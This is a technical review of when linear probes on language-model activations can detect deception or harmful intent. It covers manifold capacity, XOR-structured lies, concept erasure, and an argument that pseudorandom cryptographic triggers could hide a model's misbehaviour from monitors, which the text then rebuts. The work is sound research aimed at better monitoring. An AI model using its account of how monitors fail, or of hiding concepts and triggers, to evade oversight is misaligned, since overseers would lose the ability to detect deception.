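| 0 | 0 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | about 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | about 820 |
| 1 | 3.2 | about 370 |
| unlimited | – | about 200 |

Capacity falls by nine tenths when a class's radius is half its distance from the origin. For small classes, only the product R√D_M matters, so a radius of 0.1 in 100 dimensions reduces capacity about as much as a radius of 0.2 in 25. Chung and Abbott point out that representations with equal capacity can therefore have quite different shapes.

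The effective dimension of a class is often far below the number of directions in which it varies. Chung and colleagues studied the spread of one class of photographs in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. The class varied in 1,023 directions, but mostly along a few of them, and a scaled-down copy had an effective dimension of about 15. As they enlarged the copy, the directions with less variation began to matter, and the capacity fell quickly. A shape with two corners on each of 100 axes has an effective dimension of only about 9 when it is small.

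High dimensionality makes a class harder to separate here, whereas it helped in the earlier formula for learning from a few examples. That formula describes a typical new activation, whose deviations from the class mean spread over many directions and mostly cancel in the score. Capacity instead requires even the worst point of the hull to be on the correct side, and at that point the deviations all add up. A monitor that is allowed some mistakes is closer to the few-examples case.

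### When one label is rare

So far about half the classes have had each label. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so the labels that a monitor cares about are much less balanced. Let f be the fraction of classes with the rarer label. The probe can now gain from a bias b, and with no required margin Chung and colleagues' formula is

1/α(f) = the minimum over b of f/α(b) + (1 − f)/α(−b)

The rare classes must meet a larger margin, b, while the common ones can overshoot by the same amount. For isolated points, this increases the capacity. With f = 1%, the best bias is about 1.7 and the capacity is about 19 points per dimension, compared with 2 for equal labels. As f becomes very small, the capacity grows roughly as 1/(f·|log f|). The same effect made Candès and Sur's unequal classes easier to separate by chance.

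A rare label raises the capacity less when the classes are large. The bias has to grow in proportion to R to clear the many common classes. This makes the rare classes harder to separate, each by an amount that grows with the square of the bias, so their total effect on capacity grows as fR². Rarity therefore raises the capacity only while fR² is well below 1. With f = 1%, classes of radius 1 still benefit, but at radius 10, fR² reaches 1 and most of the gain is gone. When fR² is much larger than 1, the capacity falls to about 1/D even if the label is extremely rare.

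In this formula, f counts classes, not examples. Suppose a layer stores requests on 1,000 topics as separate clusters, ten of which are harmful. According to the theory, if the clusters are compact, those ten are easier to separate from the rest than 500 would be. The theory predicts no such advantage for a dataset with one honest class and one deceptive class, no matter how few deceptive examples it contains.

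### When classes share directions

The calculation assumes that classes lie in random directions relative to one another, which is unlikely for activations of real text. For example, if answers on every topic vary in length and tone, they may all vary along the same few directions.

Classes can be much easier to separate when they vary in the same directions. In the case with 4,096 dimensions and D = 20, if all the classes share the same 20 directions, the probe has to ignore only 20 dimensions in total instead of 20 per class. It can then separate 2 × (4,096 − 20) = 8,152 classes, even if they are unlimited in size, compared with about 200 when each class varies in its own directions. Correlated centres tend to make separation harder, because they bring classes with opposite labels closer together. Later theory, such as *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*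 (2022), deals with both kinds of correlation directly.

The current version of the theory goes by the name GLUE, for Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, set out its measures. They compute the anchor points for many random labellings and random vectors, using the actual positions of the classes. The average anchor point of a class is its centre, and the deviation of each anchor point from that average is its axis part. Three measures then describe how classes lie relative to one another:

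- Centre alignment is the average size of the dot product between the centres of two classes.
- Axis alignment is the same average for the axis parts, and shows how far classes vary in common directions.
- Centre-axis alignment compares the centre of one class with the axis part of another.

GLUE also includes a brute-force check of the capacity, which projects the activations onto random n-dimensional subspaces and tests whether the classes are still separable. The critical dimension is the smallest n at which they are separable in at least half of the projections, and the capacity is the number of classes divided by this dimension.

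*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied an earlier version of this analysis to BERT and similar transformers. It grouped their activations by word, part of speech or type of named entity, with 50 examples per group. BERT learns by guessing hidden words. At the position of a hidden word, the capacity for these groups rose from layer to layer as their radius, dimension and centre correlations fell. Where the word was visible, the capacity fell from layer to layer. How separable a concept is within a layer can therefore depend on which token's activations a researcher reads.

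### Can the geometry predict failures on new data?

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether developers can use measurements on familiar data to predict if a model's activations will stay useful on data that nobody has collected yet. It runs these tests on image-classification networks.

They first trained five types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the optimiser and the random seed. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on its training images and reached 88–95% on test images. They then froze each network and fitted a new linear probe to its last-layer activations for images of classes it had never seen, mostly from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Networks with nearly equal test accuracy on the old classes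 differed widely in probe accuracy on the new ones. Test accuracy on the old classes only weakly predicted probe accuracy on the new ones, while two GLUE measures on the old classes predicted it much better.

One of the two was effective dimension. The other was utility, a number Ψ between 0 and 1 that falls when a network compresses its classes without a matching gain in separability. The two enter the critical dimension as

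N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

Higher values of both were associated with better results on new classes. Based on capacity alone, one would expect the opposite for dimension, since a smaller dimension makes the old classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that a network that compresses its classes too much keeps only the few features needed for the old task, such as the grass behind a cow, and loses others that would have been useful for a new one.

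Chou and colleagues then applied this rule to 20 published image networks, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet, the data they were trained for. For 14 of the networks, both measures favoured the same set, usually the older one. When they fitted new probes on nine further datasets, the favoured weights did better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. They report 37.2% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure equals 67 out of 180, so it seems to cover all 20 networks. On the same 126 comparisons, their table of results gives about 32%, so the geometric rule's advantage is slightly larger.

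The 126 comparisons are not fully independent, because eight of the 14 networks belong to a single family, RegNet. The rule was right in 58 of 72 cases for those eight, but in only 12 of 27 for the three vision transformers. The vision transformers are the closest relatives of language models in the study, which did not test language itself. The rule also did not hold for a different kind of shift, in which the classes stay the same but the images are blurred or noisy. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor for that kind of shift.

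The design also can't show whether an old probe will keep working on new data, which matters most for monitoring. Chou and colleagues fitted a new probe for every new dataset, so their markers predict only whether the activations will support some good probe. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in a study of how networks train, and measures the quality of the representation and the readout separately. In the earlier case of denied knowledge, a new probe succeeded after an old one had failed, so the fault was in the readout, and the activations would probably have passed a test of the representation.

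### Capacity for two classes and one labelling

With only two classes, averaging over random labellings makes little sense, because the only labelling that needs separating is the one that tells the classes apart. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore use a version for fixed labels. They multiply each activation x_i by its label y_i, which is +1 or −1. All weighted sums of these signed activations, with no negative weights, form a cone. Then

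N* = the average of ‖Π(t)‖²

where t is a random vector of independent standard normal numbers and Π(t) is the point of the cone nearest to t. N* is the number of random dimensions that the two classes need in order to remain separable, and the capacity is 2/N*.

This follows from a version of the convex-hull criterion. After a projection, no hyperplane through the origin can separate the classes with a margin if some weighted sum of the signed activations is zero. That sum was a vector in the cone before the projection mapped it to zero. The classes therefore stay separable as long as none of the discarded directions lies in the cone. The wider the cone, the more dimensions the researcher has to keep to avoid discarding a direction inside it.

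If 256 activations are nearly orthogonal to one another, the random vector t has 256 independent components along the signed activations, each a standard normal number. The nearest point of the cone keeps the positive components and replaces the negative ones with zero. The square of a standard normal number averages 1, and about half the components are positive, so each activation contributes 1/2 on average and N* is about 256 × 1/2 = 128, whatever the labels. This agrees with Cover's two points per dimension and gives a capacity of about 0.016. If all the activations of one class instead lay at a single point and those of the other class at the opposite point, every signed activation would point the same way. The cone would be a single ray, N* would be 1/2 and the capacity would be 4.

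### A short rise before each answer

Chun and colleagues used this measure to follow language models through a written chain of reasoning. Their main task was to evaluate nested Boolean expressions with 31 operations, arranged in a tree five levels high. For example, ((True and False) or (True xor True)) is a smaller expression with three operations. They generated 256 expressions, half of them true, and asked the model to solve the numbered operations in order, writing out the logic and then the result of each. Because the format was fixed, they could compare all 256 texts at the same stage.

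The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, which gave the right final answer for 254 of the 256 expressions. When it had to answer without writing out steps, its accuracy was 59%, so it needed the reasoning.

The second task is closer to ordinary language. The model reads a paragraph about an applicant's age, income, credit score and savings, mixed with irrelevant facts. It compares each figure with a threshold, combines the four results into two group decisions, then combines those into a verdict. Ministral got all 256 cases right.

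For each operation, Chun and colleagues labelled the activations by its true result and calculated the capacity at successive points in the text. In layer 20, the capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell back to its starting level. It rose again, though less, when a later operation needed that result as an input. Throughout, the activations varied in only about ten effective dimensions. The rise began in layers 13 to 15 and spread to the other layers. Afterwards, the middle layers lost the separability first, and the early layers kept it for a while.

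Chun and colleagues tested whether the second rise occurred only because the model was about to write the earlier result again. They told the model to replace its logic lines with asterisks, and the capacity for the inputs still rose, so the model seems to prepare them for use in the calculation. The model also attended more strongly to an operation's direct inputs when their capacity was high, with a correlation of 0.72, which fits this account.

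The Boolean pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which got 96.9% of final answers correct, and in gpt-oss-20b, which got 78.1%. The eligibility pattern held when the models wrote free sentences with a short tag before each step, where Ministral was right in 83.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 64.8%. These are all small or medium-sized open models working through a tree fixed in advance, and the study leaves open whether larger models behave the same way on open-ended problems.

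### Why probes stayed accurate after capacity fell

Linear probes fitted to an operation's result remained more than 90% accurate while the model worked through the next two operations, although capacity was by then close to its random baseline. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model retains the information but no longer keeps it in a form ready for use, which frees room in the residual stream for the next step.

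Part of the gap could arise simply because capacity allows no errors, while 90% accuracy allows one in ten. Suppose that 256 activations form two tight clusters at opposite points, with small unrelated differences within each cluster, but one activation in ten lies in the wrong cluster. A probe that cuts between the clusters is right 90% of the time. To separate the other 26 activations as well, a hyperplane would have to use the small differences within each cluster. This is the earlier problem of random points with 10% rare labels, which takes about 0.255 dimensions per example. The misplaced activations therefore raise N* from about 1/2 to about 66, which is more than half the value for 256 orthogonal points, and reduce the capacity from 4 to 0.03.

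A modest loss of accuracy can thus look like a collapse in capacity. Chun and colleagues may still be right about the mechanism, because they also have evidence that the model moves the information. They found the hyperplane with the largest margin at each stage and compared the directions. While the model was working out the logic, most operations had directions nearly orthogonal to those of other operations, except at the lowest level of the tree. Just before the model wrote the result, the directions for all the operations pointed the same way, presumably along a general direction for "True" or "False". When the model later used a result as an input, the direction changed again. It then depended mainly on whether the input was on the left or the right of the new operation, and it was mostly orthogonal to the direction from when the model first computed that result.

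For a probe with fixed weights, this movement matters more than the fall in capacity. The accuracy above 90% comes from probes tested at the same position where they were fitted. If a researcher fitted w to activations from when the model was solving an operation, then applied it when the model reused the result, the score would mostly measure something else. A monitor that averages the scores from one w over every token of a response assumes that the concept stays in roughly the same direction throughout.

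Some concepts may meet that assumption. The directions were shared just before each result, and those for left and right inputs were stable across the whole tree, so a probe fitted at one operation should often work at the corresponding point of another. Directions also don't have to match closely, since Llorente-Saguer's two directions for harmful intent were 73 degrees apart and still ranked prompts well when swapped. An intention to deceive could persist through a whole response or come and go like the result of a Boolean operation. The safest test is to fit a probe at one stage of a response and score it at the others.

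### How well the assumptions fit a monitor

The original theory averages over random labellings, assumes random orientations and allows no classification errors. The assumption about orientations is now the least serious of these limitations, because GLUE and the two-class formula use the activations' actual positions.

A bigger obstacle is that capacity is averaged over random labels. High capacity means that a layer could support most ways of dividing its classes into two groups, but a monitor needs only one division. A layer with low capacity can still separate deceptive from honest answers if that division happens to follow a strong direction, and a layer with high capacity can fail to separate them. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses only labellings that pick out one class from all the rest, which is closer to the task of finding one kind of harmful request among many harmless kinds,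 but it still averages over the choice of class. The fixed-label measure of Chun and colleagues removes the average.

The requirement that no point be misclassified is the hardest to reconcile with practice. Deception labels contain mistakes, including those in the MASK benchmark, and the calculation above shows how much even one misplaced example in ten can distort N*. Ordinary classifiers usually handle this with slack, which lets each example fall on the wrong side for a penalty. Chung points out that this method fails for whole manifolds, because the separate allowances for infinitely many points can't simply be added up, and builds an alternative version with slack. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) gives a capacity for fixed labels with an explicit error tolerance ε. That theory covers probes that predict a number, such as a position or an angle,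 and a monitor would need the equivalent for yes/no labels.

The theory assumes that the shape of each manifold is known, and Chung and colleagues leave performance on new samples as one of their open problems. No dataset contains every kind of deceptive answer, so the measured hull is only the hull of the sample, and a new kind of deception may lie well outside it.

Apparently nobody has measured manifold capacity for deception or harmful intent. The closest results concern simpler properties or use other measures. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied whether a model's answer is correct, across eleven language models. Information about correctness occupied two to eight dimensions of a residual stream with at least 768, and a classifier based on the two class means was enough to detect it. This shape is favourable for a probe, but probes transferred to other datasets only when they were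 trained on several datasets jointly. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) compared models of different widths and found that linear probes for emotion worked well only when the layer was wide enough. The paper used emotion as a stand-in for safety because both are abstract, which is a reasonable but untested assumption.

The missing measurement would not be difficult to make with Bajwa and Poesio's paired prompts, which give 612 activations. If these were nearly orthogonal, N* would be about 306. Real activations are not nearly orthogonal, so the better baseline would be N* for the same activations with the labels "honest" and "deceptive" swapped at random within each pair. If N* were much smaller with the true labels, the two instructions would have produced compact classes. Repeating the calculation at each token would show how long the classes stay compact.

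## Which concepts must a linear probe fail to read?

A linear probe cannot read some concepts without error, no matter how many examples it is trained on, because of how those concepts are arranged in the activations. The probe may make only a few mistakes, but in the worst cases no detector of any kind can do better than guessing.

Overlapping convex hulls are the least serious obstacle, since a probe can work very well without separating the classes perfectly. Suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and the two centres are four standard deviations apart. A normal distribution has no outer edge, so the two classes' hulls will overlap in a large enough sample. A hyperplane halfway between the centres still classifies 97.7% of new examples correctly, with an AUROC of 0.998.

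### When the class means coincide

*LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing concepts from activations, proves that when the average activation is the same in both classes, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This limit on linear predictors is called linear guardedness.

A loss measures how wrong a score is. It is convex if the loss of an average of several scores is never greater than the average of their losses. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the logistic loss and the squared error.

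Let μ be the mean activation that the two classes share. Because the score is linear, any probe with weights w and bias b has an average score of w·μ + b in both classes. The loss is convex, so the average loss in each class is at least the loss from giving every member that average score. The probe's expected loss is therefore at least that of guessing w·μ + b for every input, and so at least that of the best constant guess.

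The converse also holds: if no linear probe improves on the best constant guess under the logistic loss, the class means must be equal. The best constant guess has w = 0 and gives every example the probability p, the share of positives in the data. Moving w a small step from zero along μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the positive and negative classes, reduces the expected loss at a rate of p(1 − p)·‖μ₁ − μ₀‖². This rate is positive unless the means are equal, so any difference between them lets a logistic probe improve on the constant guess, though the improvement may be very small.

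These results apply to expected loss over every example the model could produce. In a finite sample, the two means nearly always differ slightly by chance, and with enough dimensions a probe can separate the training set, just as it could with random labels. Its expected loss on new examples is still no lower than that of the constant guess.

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) is a method that makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper gives an example in which each activation has two numbers. The first, r, is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is r + z, where z is the label, also +1 or −1. Setting the second number to zero hides the label, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which hides the label equally well with a mean squared change of only 1.

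The paper used the method to test whether language models rely on linearly readable information. Erasing linearly readable information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA-13B raised the model's prediction error from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.66. If the model had kept an equally usable nonlinear copy of this information, the error should have risen much less. The paper leaves open whether a model trained with this erasure in place would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

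### Equal means do not always mean chance accuracy

The theorem covers only convex losses, so it does not limit a probe's error rate or AUROC. Suppose a probe gives every honest response a score of 0, 99% of deceptive responses a score of 1, and the other 1% a score of −99. Both classes average 0, so their means coincide in this direction. A threshold of 0.5 still catches 99% of the deceptive responses with no false alarms, and the AUROC is 0.99. Under a convex loss, the penalty for the rare scores of −99 is so large that the probe gains nothing overall.

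*Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, therefore makes too strong a claim when it states that no linear probe can beat chance accuracy if all the classes have the same mean.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make the same distinction for AUROC. They add that logistic regression won't find such a direction by itself. If the means are exactly equal on the fitting data, the best logistic probe gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on that data is 0.5. A researcher could still find the direction by fitting a probe to other data or by directly minimising the number of mistakes.

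### Lying as an XOR

Lying can naturally produce equal means. Suppose a model lies when what it says about a proposition differs from what it believes. Let s be +1 if the model says the proposition is true and −1 if it says it is false, and let u encode its belief in the same way. A lie is then the XOR of the two features, because it occurs when exactly one of them is positive. If a layer stores only these two features, each along its own direction, the activation is (s, u), which has four possible values.

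| The model believes | The model says | Activation (s, u) | Label | Score s − u − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | (1, 1) | honest | −1 |
| false | false | (−1, −1) | honest | −1 |
| false | true | (1, −1) | lie | 1 |
| true | false | (−1, 1) | lie | −3 |

If the two kinds of lie are equally common and the two kinds of honest answer are equally common, then lies and honest answers both have a mean activation of (0, 0). The theorem then applies, whatever the overall share of lies.

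The AUROC is 0.5 for every w. Reversing both s and u flips the sign of w·x while turning each lie into the other kind of lie and each honest answer into the other kind of honest answer. The values of w·x in each class are therefore symmetric around zero, so a random lie is as likely to score above a random honest answer as below it.

Even so, the score in the last column classifies three of the four cases correctly. With a threshold of zero, it flags every lie in which the model affirms something it disbelieves and no honest answers, but it misses every lie in which the model denies something it believes. The AUROC is still 0.5 because the missed lies score below all the honest answers. Logistic regression would not produce these weights because, by the theorem, its best fit is a constant prediction.

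A dataset hides this problem if the model affirms every proposition in it. Then s is always +1, and the model lies exactly when it disbelieves the proposition. A probe for belief detects these lies perfectly, but it misclassifies every case in which the model denies a proposition.

The same four cases show that a concept can be unreadable overall but easy to read within a subgroup, because among propositions the model believes, the lies are exactly the denials. A related result that He et al. prove for image data also applies to lying. Suppose lies and honest answers have the same mean activation within each belief group, m₁ for propositions the model believes and m₀ for the others. The overall means for lies and honest answers then differ by β(m₁ − m₀), where β is the share of believed propositions among the lies minus their share among the honest answers. So if lying is associated with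 belief, and belief shifts the mean activation, lying cannot satisfy linear guardedness both overall and within each group.

He and colleagues found this kind of leftover information in practice when they applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four models, classifiers could still detect an erased attribute among photographs that shared the other attribute. A monitor could exploit the same effect by first estimating what the model believes and then using a separate lie probe for each belief.

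### One extra direction is enough

The problem disappears if the layer also stores the product su. The activation becomes (s, u, c·su), where c is the strength of the new feature. The product is −1 for every lie and +1 for every honest answer, so a probe with w = (0, 0, −1) separates them with a margin of c. If each number also contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, this probe is right with probability Φ(c/σ). Even a small c is therefore enough if σ is smaller.

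Whether a model stores the product probably depends on how it comes to lie. A model that first forms an intention to lie has to combine it with its belief to produce a statement, so the statement is the XOR of intention and belief. A model that has only learned to give a false answer to certain questions may never represent that intention. A probe could therefore detect deliberate lies but miss learned ones.

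*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an early example, from the board game Othello, of how the choice of label matters. Researchers trained a model on sequences of moves and probed it for whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes trained on these labels had high error rates. Later linear probes succeeded using labels for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether a piece is black is the XOR of that feature and whose turn it is, so the first probes were trained to read an XOR of what the model stored.

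### Do language models store XORs?

In 2024 Sam Marks tested the claim that language models make XORs linearly decodable, even XORs with no apparent use, expecting to refute it. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then fitted linear probes to LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop.

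One of the labels was the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word not". A model has no obvious use for this feature, but a linear probe predicted it almost perfectly on held-out statements. The same was true of every other XOR that Marks tried, including one for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Held-out accuracy matters here because the training set had only about 2,400 city statements in 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels on it.

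Marks also split the statements into those that contain "not" and those that don't, and subtracted each group's own mean. Both groups then had the same mean, so linear probes could no longer read whether a statement contained "not". They could still read the XOR of that feature with the speaker's name, so the XOR had its own direction.

The result was puzzling because it seemed to imply that probes should fail on even slightly different data. Let a be the feature that a researcher wants to read and b an unrelated one, both +1 or −1, and let the activation be (a, b, c·ab). If b is +1 throughout the training data, then a and ab are identical there, and the difference of means points along (1, 0, c). On new data where b is −1, this direction gives a score of

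a · (1 − c²)

If the XOR is as strong as the basic feature (c = 1), no signal remains. If it is stronger, the probe ranks the classes backwards. With c = 0.5, the score is 60% as large as on the training data, which may be enough to separate the classes.

Results from real probes suggest that c is often small. A truth probe that Marks fitted to statements starting with "Alice:" worked well on statements starting with "Bob:". A probe fitted to plain statements worked less well on negated ones, so the XOR of truth and negation is presumably stronger than the XOR of truth and the speaker's name. The variation in the activations also suggests that c is small. Negation appeared along the direction in which the activations varied most and the speaker's name along the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

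*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes another 2024 finding that fits this account. A truth direction learned only from affirmative statements was a mixture of a general truth direction and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. Moustafa and colleagues used this in one of their deception probes, which projects each activation onto a truth direction and a polarity direction before classifying it.

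### Why the XORs might be there

Random mixing in LLaMA's architecture was not enough to make the XOR readable by a linear probe. Marks shuffled the model's weights to test the simplest explanation, that a large network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some direction is bound to match the XOR. Probes could still read the speaker's name and the word "not", but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than the 75% that a hyperplane achieves by getting three of the four cases right.

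Marks leaned towards a second explanation, in which the XOR is a by-product of features that the model does use. If a and b are 0 or 1, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a AND b)

If a model stores two features, *a* and *b*, and anything closely related to their AND, a linear probe can read their XOR even if the model never computed the XOR separately. Other researchers suggested that the model may compute *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, because both computations share the same components. Models may also compute many combinations of features early on in case a later layer needs one.

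The finding may not be universal. One researcher tried something similar on another model with product reviews. Probes for the two basic features exceeded 90% accuracy, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75%, which is again the accuracy a hyperplane can reach using only the two basic features. The researcher described this result as tentative.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) tested the by-product explanation in a toy network. The network had 100 yes/no inputs, of which three were on at a time, and had to compute the AND of every pair using 1,000 neurons. Each neuron learned to give every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, apparently at random. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of the weights they give the two inputs. Each group responds differently to the four possible combinations of the inputs, so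 one weighted sum of the groups' responses gives the AND and another gives the XOR, although nobody had trained the network to compute XORs.

A probe needs larger weights to read the XOR than to read a single input. In Newgas's worked example, the vector of weights on the four groups is about 2.4 times as long for the XOR. Penalties on large weights will therefore usually steer a probe towards the basic feature, which would explain why probes often transfer to new data even though XORs are present. Newgas notes that some penalties can have the opposite effect.

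The toy results only partly support the by-product explanation. A similar pattern of readout weights appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at random values, so random mixing may also contribute. The clean circuit also depended on few inputs being active at once. When ten or more of the 100 were on, the network began to shift toward cruder solutions.

However, models can't store every XOR. N features have 2^N − 1 XORs, counting single features and combinations of three or more, which is over a million for 20 features. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that a layer needs at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions for linear probes to read all of them without error. With LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions, this is impossible for more than 24 features. Marks's experiments involved XORs of two features. There are far fewer of these, and even many of them may be too weak to matter.

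### Concepts in the middle of a range

A linear probe also has trouble with a concept that holds only for intermediate values of a feature. Suppose a layer stores a model's confidence in a statement as a number f, which is −1 when the model is sure the statement is false, 0 when it is unsure and +1 when it is sure the statement is true. A probe for "the model is unsure" then has to separate the middle of the range from both ends. If half the examples are unsure and a quarter lie at each end, both class means are zero and the AUROC is 0.5. The best single threshold on f classifies 75% of the examples correctly, because it has to group one end with the middle.

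Adding f² as an extra input solves the problem, because the score ½ − f² is positive in the middle of the range and negative at both ends. The same method works for lying. The sum s + u is 0 for both kinds of lie and ±2 for the two kinds of honest answer, so lies fall in the middle of its range, and 2 − (s + u)² separates them from honest answers.

A probe that uses the square of every number in an activation and the product of every pair needs far more data than a linear probe. An activation with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million such terms, so the probe could fit meaningless labels on millions of examples. Researchers can avoid this by first choosing a few directions that probably matter. Ten directions produce only 55 quadratic terms, but if the chosen directions miss the relevant feature, the probe can't recover it.

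A probe with added quadratic terms still cannot read the XOR of three independent, balanced features. Every square and every product of two features has the same average in both classes, so the equal-means theorem applies to this probe too. Reading the XOR requires the product of all three features.

*Convergent Evolution* gives an extreme case with many bands. If the whole numbers from 0 to 999 lie at equal steps along a line and are labeled "even" or "odd", a linear probe can cut the line only once, and each side will contain almost as many even numbers as odd ones. At best, the probe gets 501 of the 1,000 right. The class means are 499 and 500, so the numbers don't satisfy linear guardedness and a logistic probe can technically beat the constant guess, but the gain is useless.

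Whether a linear probe can read a concept depends on how the model arranges the concept's values, which don't have to lie along a line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the days of the week among its counterexamples to the claim that models represent every feature as a direction, because some models arrange them in a circle. A straight line can still separate one day from the other six, or the weekend from the working week, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, at least within the plane of that circle.

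### When the signal is absent

A more flexible probe helps only if the activations contain information about the concept. If the activations have exactly the same distribution whether or not the concept is present, every detector that reads them has an AUROC of 0.5, and none can beat the best constant guess.

When a model sincerely believes something false, a lie probe has no lie to detect. In the earlier example, the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the probe should report honesty when the model says so. That result doesn't tell a user whether the answer is true.

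The activations still contain information about the model's answer, so a classifier trained on many statements about capitals could learn that "Sydney" is wrong. But it would learn this from the training labels, not from any doubt in the model, and it would not help detect a false belief about a subject the labels didn't cover.

The same problem could arise with harmful behaviour. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, contrasts a model that knows its behaviour is harmful with one that believes the behaviour is good. A probe for conflict between belief and behaviour could detect the first model but not the second. A probe for the harmful behaviour itself might still work, since it doesn't require the model to disapprove of what it is doing.

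### Can cryptography hide a concept?

Activations can contain information that is infeasible to extract. Haralambiev argues that this could defeat every efficient probe, linear or not. The argument uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which takes an input and a secret key k and returns a string of bits. Nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish these bits from coin tosses. In the argument, a hypothetical model misbehaves on an input x exactly when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1.

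Haralambiev's theorem assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. Under that assumption, an efficient algorithm that can query the model on inputs of its choice still cannot produce a classifier that is noticeably more than 50% accurate at predicting whether the model will misbehave on new inputs.

The proof shows that any successful algorithm could be used to break the pseudorandom function. Suppose someone can query a function without knowing whether it is F_k or truly random. They use the function to imitate the model, run the algorithm on the imitation, and test the resulting classifier on new inputs. If the function is truly random, its bits on new inputs are independent of everything the algorithm has seen, so the classifier is right half the time. If the function is F_k, the classifier does better. They can therefore use the classifier's accuracy to tell which function they have, which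 contradicts the assumption that nobody can.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to a classifier that cannot run the model on the new input. A classifier with access to the model could run it and see whether it misbehaves. A probe has this access because it reads the activations the model produces while processing that input.

Haralambiev nevertheless extends the theorem to linear probes. Haralambiev argues in the appendix that the activations and the probe's score are both efficiently computable from the input, so together they form an efficient classifier of the kind the theorem rules out. This proof fails because computing the activations requires the key, which someone who has only the sealed box doesn't have.

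A counterexample shows that the conclusion is also false. Suppose the model's weights contain k and one of its activations is the first bit of F_k(x). The activations are efficient to compute and the model has a pseudorandom trigger, so the stated conditions hold. Yet a linear probe that reads this one activation predicts the misbehaviour perfectly, and a researcher could fit it from a modest number of labelled examples.

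Such a bit is quite likely to appear somewhere, because the model has to compute whether to misbehave before it can do so. In a transformer, the score for each possible next token is a linear function of the final activation, apart from a rescaling. If the model started every harmful answer with one token and every harmless answer with another, the difference between the two tokens' scores would be a linear probe for the trigger.

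Haralambiev partly acknowledges the gap in an appendix note, which says that the analysis treats the model's internal computation as a black box and so assumes that the weights don't reveal how they compute F_k. Haralambiev conjectures that the result extends to a researcher who can see inside the model, and says that proving this would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic tool. Obfuscation would hide the key from someone who inspects the weights, but it would not by itself keep the trigger bit out of every activation, especially once the model has begun to act on it.

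*LEACE* gives a more modest version of the idea in a footnote, saying that activations could in the worst case encode a concept cryptographically. For example, a layer could store the XOR of the concept and the first bit of F_k(x). Without the key k, the stored bit would look random, and no efficient probe on that layer could decode the concept. A later layer whose weights contain the key could recover and use the concept, and a probe there might read it easily. Anyone with the model's weights would also have the key, unless it was hidden within them.

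There is no evidence that any language model does this. Haralambiev suggests that ordinary safety training could push models towards triggers this complex, but lists their actual complexity as an open question. In Haralambiev's experiment, deception probes almost always caught an openly hostile model but often missed one that presented the same hostility as protective. Cryptographic hardness cannot explain the misses, because the hostility depended on a topic that anyone could recognise.

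## How many concepts can one layer hold in a form that linear probes can read?

A linear probe can fail on a concept even when the concept has its own direction in a layer, because other concepts share the same dimensions. A language model's residual stream has a few thousand dimensions per token, and the model probably needs far more concepts than that to write about subjects as varied as tennis, tax law and grief. The number of concepts that linear probes can read depends mainly on how many occur in the same text.

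### Two claims in one hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks store concepts as directions in their activations. An early observation behind it came from word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into current research. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 11 new papers used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

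The survey distinguishes the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction from the weak claim that some features are. A single counterexample refutes the strong claim, but hardly anything can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features they meant.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis differently. Their first claim, linear representation, is that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

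x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

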